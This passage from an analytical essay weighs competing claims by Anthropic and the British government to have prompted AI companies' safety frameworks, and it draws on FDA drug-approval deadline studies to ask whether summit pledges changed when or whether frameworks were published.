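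The deadline was also tied to the signatories' own plans, because no government forced them to sign and a company is more likely to promise something it already intends to do. Some of the link between signing and publishing is therefore probably due to which companies chose to sign. This can't be the whole explanation, since six of the original sixteen signatories had no framework at the deadline. Those six may have changed their plans, or valued the announcement in Seoul more than the work that was supposed to follow.

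### Anthropic's claim of credit

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards". As evidence, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That is accurate for OpenAI, whose framework came 90 days after Anthropic's policy, but it understates the gap for Google DeepMind, whose framework came after 241 days, or almost eight months.

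There is a good case that Anthropic encouraged other companies to publish frameworks. It published first and said at the time that it hoped to influence competitors, so it had that aim before they followed. It claims only to have encouraged them, so they could also have had other reasons. OpenAI acknowledged other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, and Anthropic was the only major developer known to have one.

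The details of that acknowledgement are less favourable to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) links the phrase "Responsible Scaling Policies" to a page on the ARC Evals website whose address contains the date 26 September 2023, one week after Anthropic published its policy. OpenAI may have chosen the page as a general explanation of the idea, or to avoid sending readers to a competitor. But OpenAI had worked with ARC on testing GPT-4 before Anthropic had a policy, so it could have learned of the idea without Anthropic.

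The British request, the Bletchley summit and OpenAI's promise to the summit also fell between the two companies' publications, or very close to the first. OpenAI made that promise 37 days after Anthropic published. Both Anthropic's example and the British government's questions had time to influence it.

The claim is harder to support for Google DeepMind. By May 2024, it had described a similar system to the British government, seen OpenAI's beta and prepared for the Seoul summit. If it copied a competitor, it could have copied OpenAI. When Google DeepMind announced its framework, it used the British government's term, "Responsible Capability Scaling", rather than Anthropic's. The government may have taken the idea from ARC Evals or Anthropic, so Anthropic could still have influenced Google DeepMind indirectly.

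Anthropic made the claim while defending a rewrite of its policy in which, according to Williams and Freund, it dropped its commitment to pause. It therefore had an interest in showing that the original policy had succeeded. Even so, Anthropic probably encouraged OpenAI to publish its framework and may have encouraged Google DeepMind, but the order of the three publications can't establish that it encouraged either company.

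### The British government's claim of credit

The British government claimed credit much sooner. In a statement to Parliament one week after the Bletchley summit, it said it had published an overview of emerging safety practices and was pleased that seven companies had chosen to "respond to this by publishing their own AI Safety Policies".

Taken literally, this gets the order wrong, since the answers and the overview came out on the same day, 38 days after Anthropic published its policy. Anthropic's ambiguous remark about what "motivated" its policy still leaves some room for earlier British influence.

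Elsewhere in the statement, the government claimed more modestly that it had used the time before the summit to "work with and encourage" companies to publish their safety policies. That is correct, since the companies were responding to the September request.

The best evidence that the government influenced companies comes from what happened after it published its overview. The government said in its press release of 27 October that the overview was meant to help companies "establish effective AI safety policies", and OpenAI published its framework within two months. OpenAI had described its plan for the framework that October in a document subtitled "An Update for the UK AI Safety Summit", so the summit at least gave it an occasion to announce the plan. Britain also co-hosted the Seoul summit, where it obtained the promises it had not obtained at Bletchley.

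Against this, most of the companies that received the British request wrote no framework until they had also made a pledge.

The two claims are compatible, since OpenAI may have needed both an example from Anthropic and an occasion from Britain. Each side described its own contribution and had little reason to discuss the other's.

### A deadline that moved

Research on American drug approvals better shows how to test a deadline's effect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale, had no review deadlines until 1992. Congress then gave it 12 months for standard drugs and six for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments. The deadline for standard drugs submitted after 1997 was ten months.

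*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, it estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved, expressed as a hazard ratio, which compares the chance of approval with a baseline. The models also accounted for the number of FDA staff and which large companies had submitted the drugs.

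Before there were deadlines, standard drugs showed no peak in the tenth or twelfth month. The peak appeared with the first deadline and moved when the deadline changed:

| Deadline for standard drugs | Hazard ratio in month 10 | Hazard ratio in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| 10 months | 7.8 | 3.8 |

The month-10 ratio was significantly higher under the 10-month deadline than under the 12-month one, and the month-12 ratio was significantly lower. However, the drop after month 10 under the 10-month deadline was not statistically significant.

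For priority drugs, the ratio was eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. It was still high in the seventh month but had fallen nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before 1992, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in either the fourth or the eighth.

This is much stronger evidence than the Paris cluster, and the larger number of cases is only one reason. Each drug's review period started when its manufacturer applied, so the deadlines fell on different dates, and no single event, such as a summit or a competitor's announcement, could have produced the peaks. The extra staff that the FDA hired with industry fees might have sped up reviews in general, but that would not explain why the peak moved from month 12 to month 10. The Paris deadline, by contrast, fell on the same day for every signatory and never moved.

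The FDA also had more to lose. It had to review nine out of ten drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as a target date with a penalty for missing it. By that definition, the Paris deadline barely qualifies, since the main penalty was embarrassment. But dates can influence behaviour without a formal penalty. A research brief from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, describes rushed drug approvals at the end of the month or year as responses to "informal deadlines".

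Even the drug study has limits that apply to frameworks too. It included only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so it can show that deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs (a timing effect), but not whether they led it to approve drugs it would otherwise have rejected (an adoption effect). The deadlines also did not come entirely from outside the FDA, because they were part of a bargain between Congress, the FDA and interest groups.

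Carpenter and colleagues also asked whether rushed decisions were worse. Among 337 drugs submitted from 1993 onwards, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new warning of the most serious kind, and about 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. *Time Enough for Safety*, a published comment by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, challenged the link with safety problems. A later review of the research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, calls it a potential link.

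A similar test for frameworks would compare the quality of those published just before the deadline with that of earlier ones. xAI's placeholder thresholds look rushed, but Microsoft published a detailed framework in about the same week. Six documents are too few to separate the effect of a deadline from differences between the companies.

### What better evidence would look like

Researchers can't change the Paris deadline to see how companies respond. The closest substitute may be to compare the American state laws, whose framework requirements take effect a year apart. To explain the timing of the February 2025 frameworks, we would need evidence of what companies were planning before they signed the pledge.

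| Evidence | Sign of a timing effect | Sign of an adoption effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts | Substantial drafts from before May 2024 | No work until after the pledge |
| Correspondence with governments | The company told officials early on that it planned to publish | Officials persuaded a company that had no such plans |
| Staff testimony | Employees remember a planned release date that changed | Employees remember the pledge as the reason the work began |
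| Similar companies that made no pledge | They published as well, but at other times | They published nothing |

Dated drafts would be the most direct evidence, but outsiders have only fragments of it. Amodei told the Bletchley summit how long he had worked on Anthropic's policy, which places the start of the work before the British request. Amazon's file name suggests that someone was still saving new versions the day before the Paris summit, but it doesn't show when the company wrote the first one. If Meta had a nearly complete draft in April 2024, the pledge probably affected when Meta published more than whether it did. If Meta had nothing until December, it would be more likely that the pledge led the company to adopt a framework, although it might still have written one later for other reasons.

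The most useful letter would be Donelan's September 2023 request, because its exact date is still missing. Anyone can ask for it under British freedom of information law, though officials may be able to withhold parts of it. Drafts of the Seoul commitments would help explain the later frameworks, especially if they showed which companies asked for more time or tried to remove the promise to publish.

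Testimony is most reliable if staff gave it before anyone was claiming credit. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) is a good example, because Mądry was responsible for the work and his statement has a firm date. On 6 December 2023, twelve days before OpenAI published its beta, he told a US Senate forum that his team was driving the company's work on catastrophic risk. To identify a cause, though, an interviewer would have to ask someone like him what OpenAI would have done without the summit, or without Anthropic's example. His appearance was also another government event close to the beta, and someone looking only at dates could mistake it for the cause.

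The closest equivalent to the years before the FDA had deadlines would be a group of companies that made no pledge, but it is hard to find ones that are similar in other respects. All twelve companies with a framework in December 2025 had signed the Seoul commitments, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed and had no framework. This is weak evidence that signing had an effect, because three other Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed and had no framework either. Magic, an American start-up, published its framework before it signed. The best comparison group would be companies that declined governments' invitations to join the commitments, but there is no public list of them.
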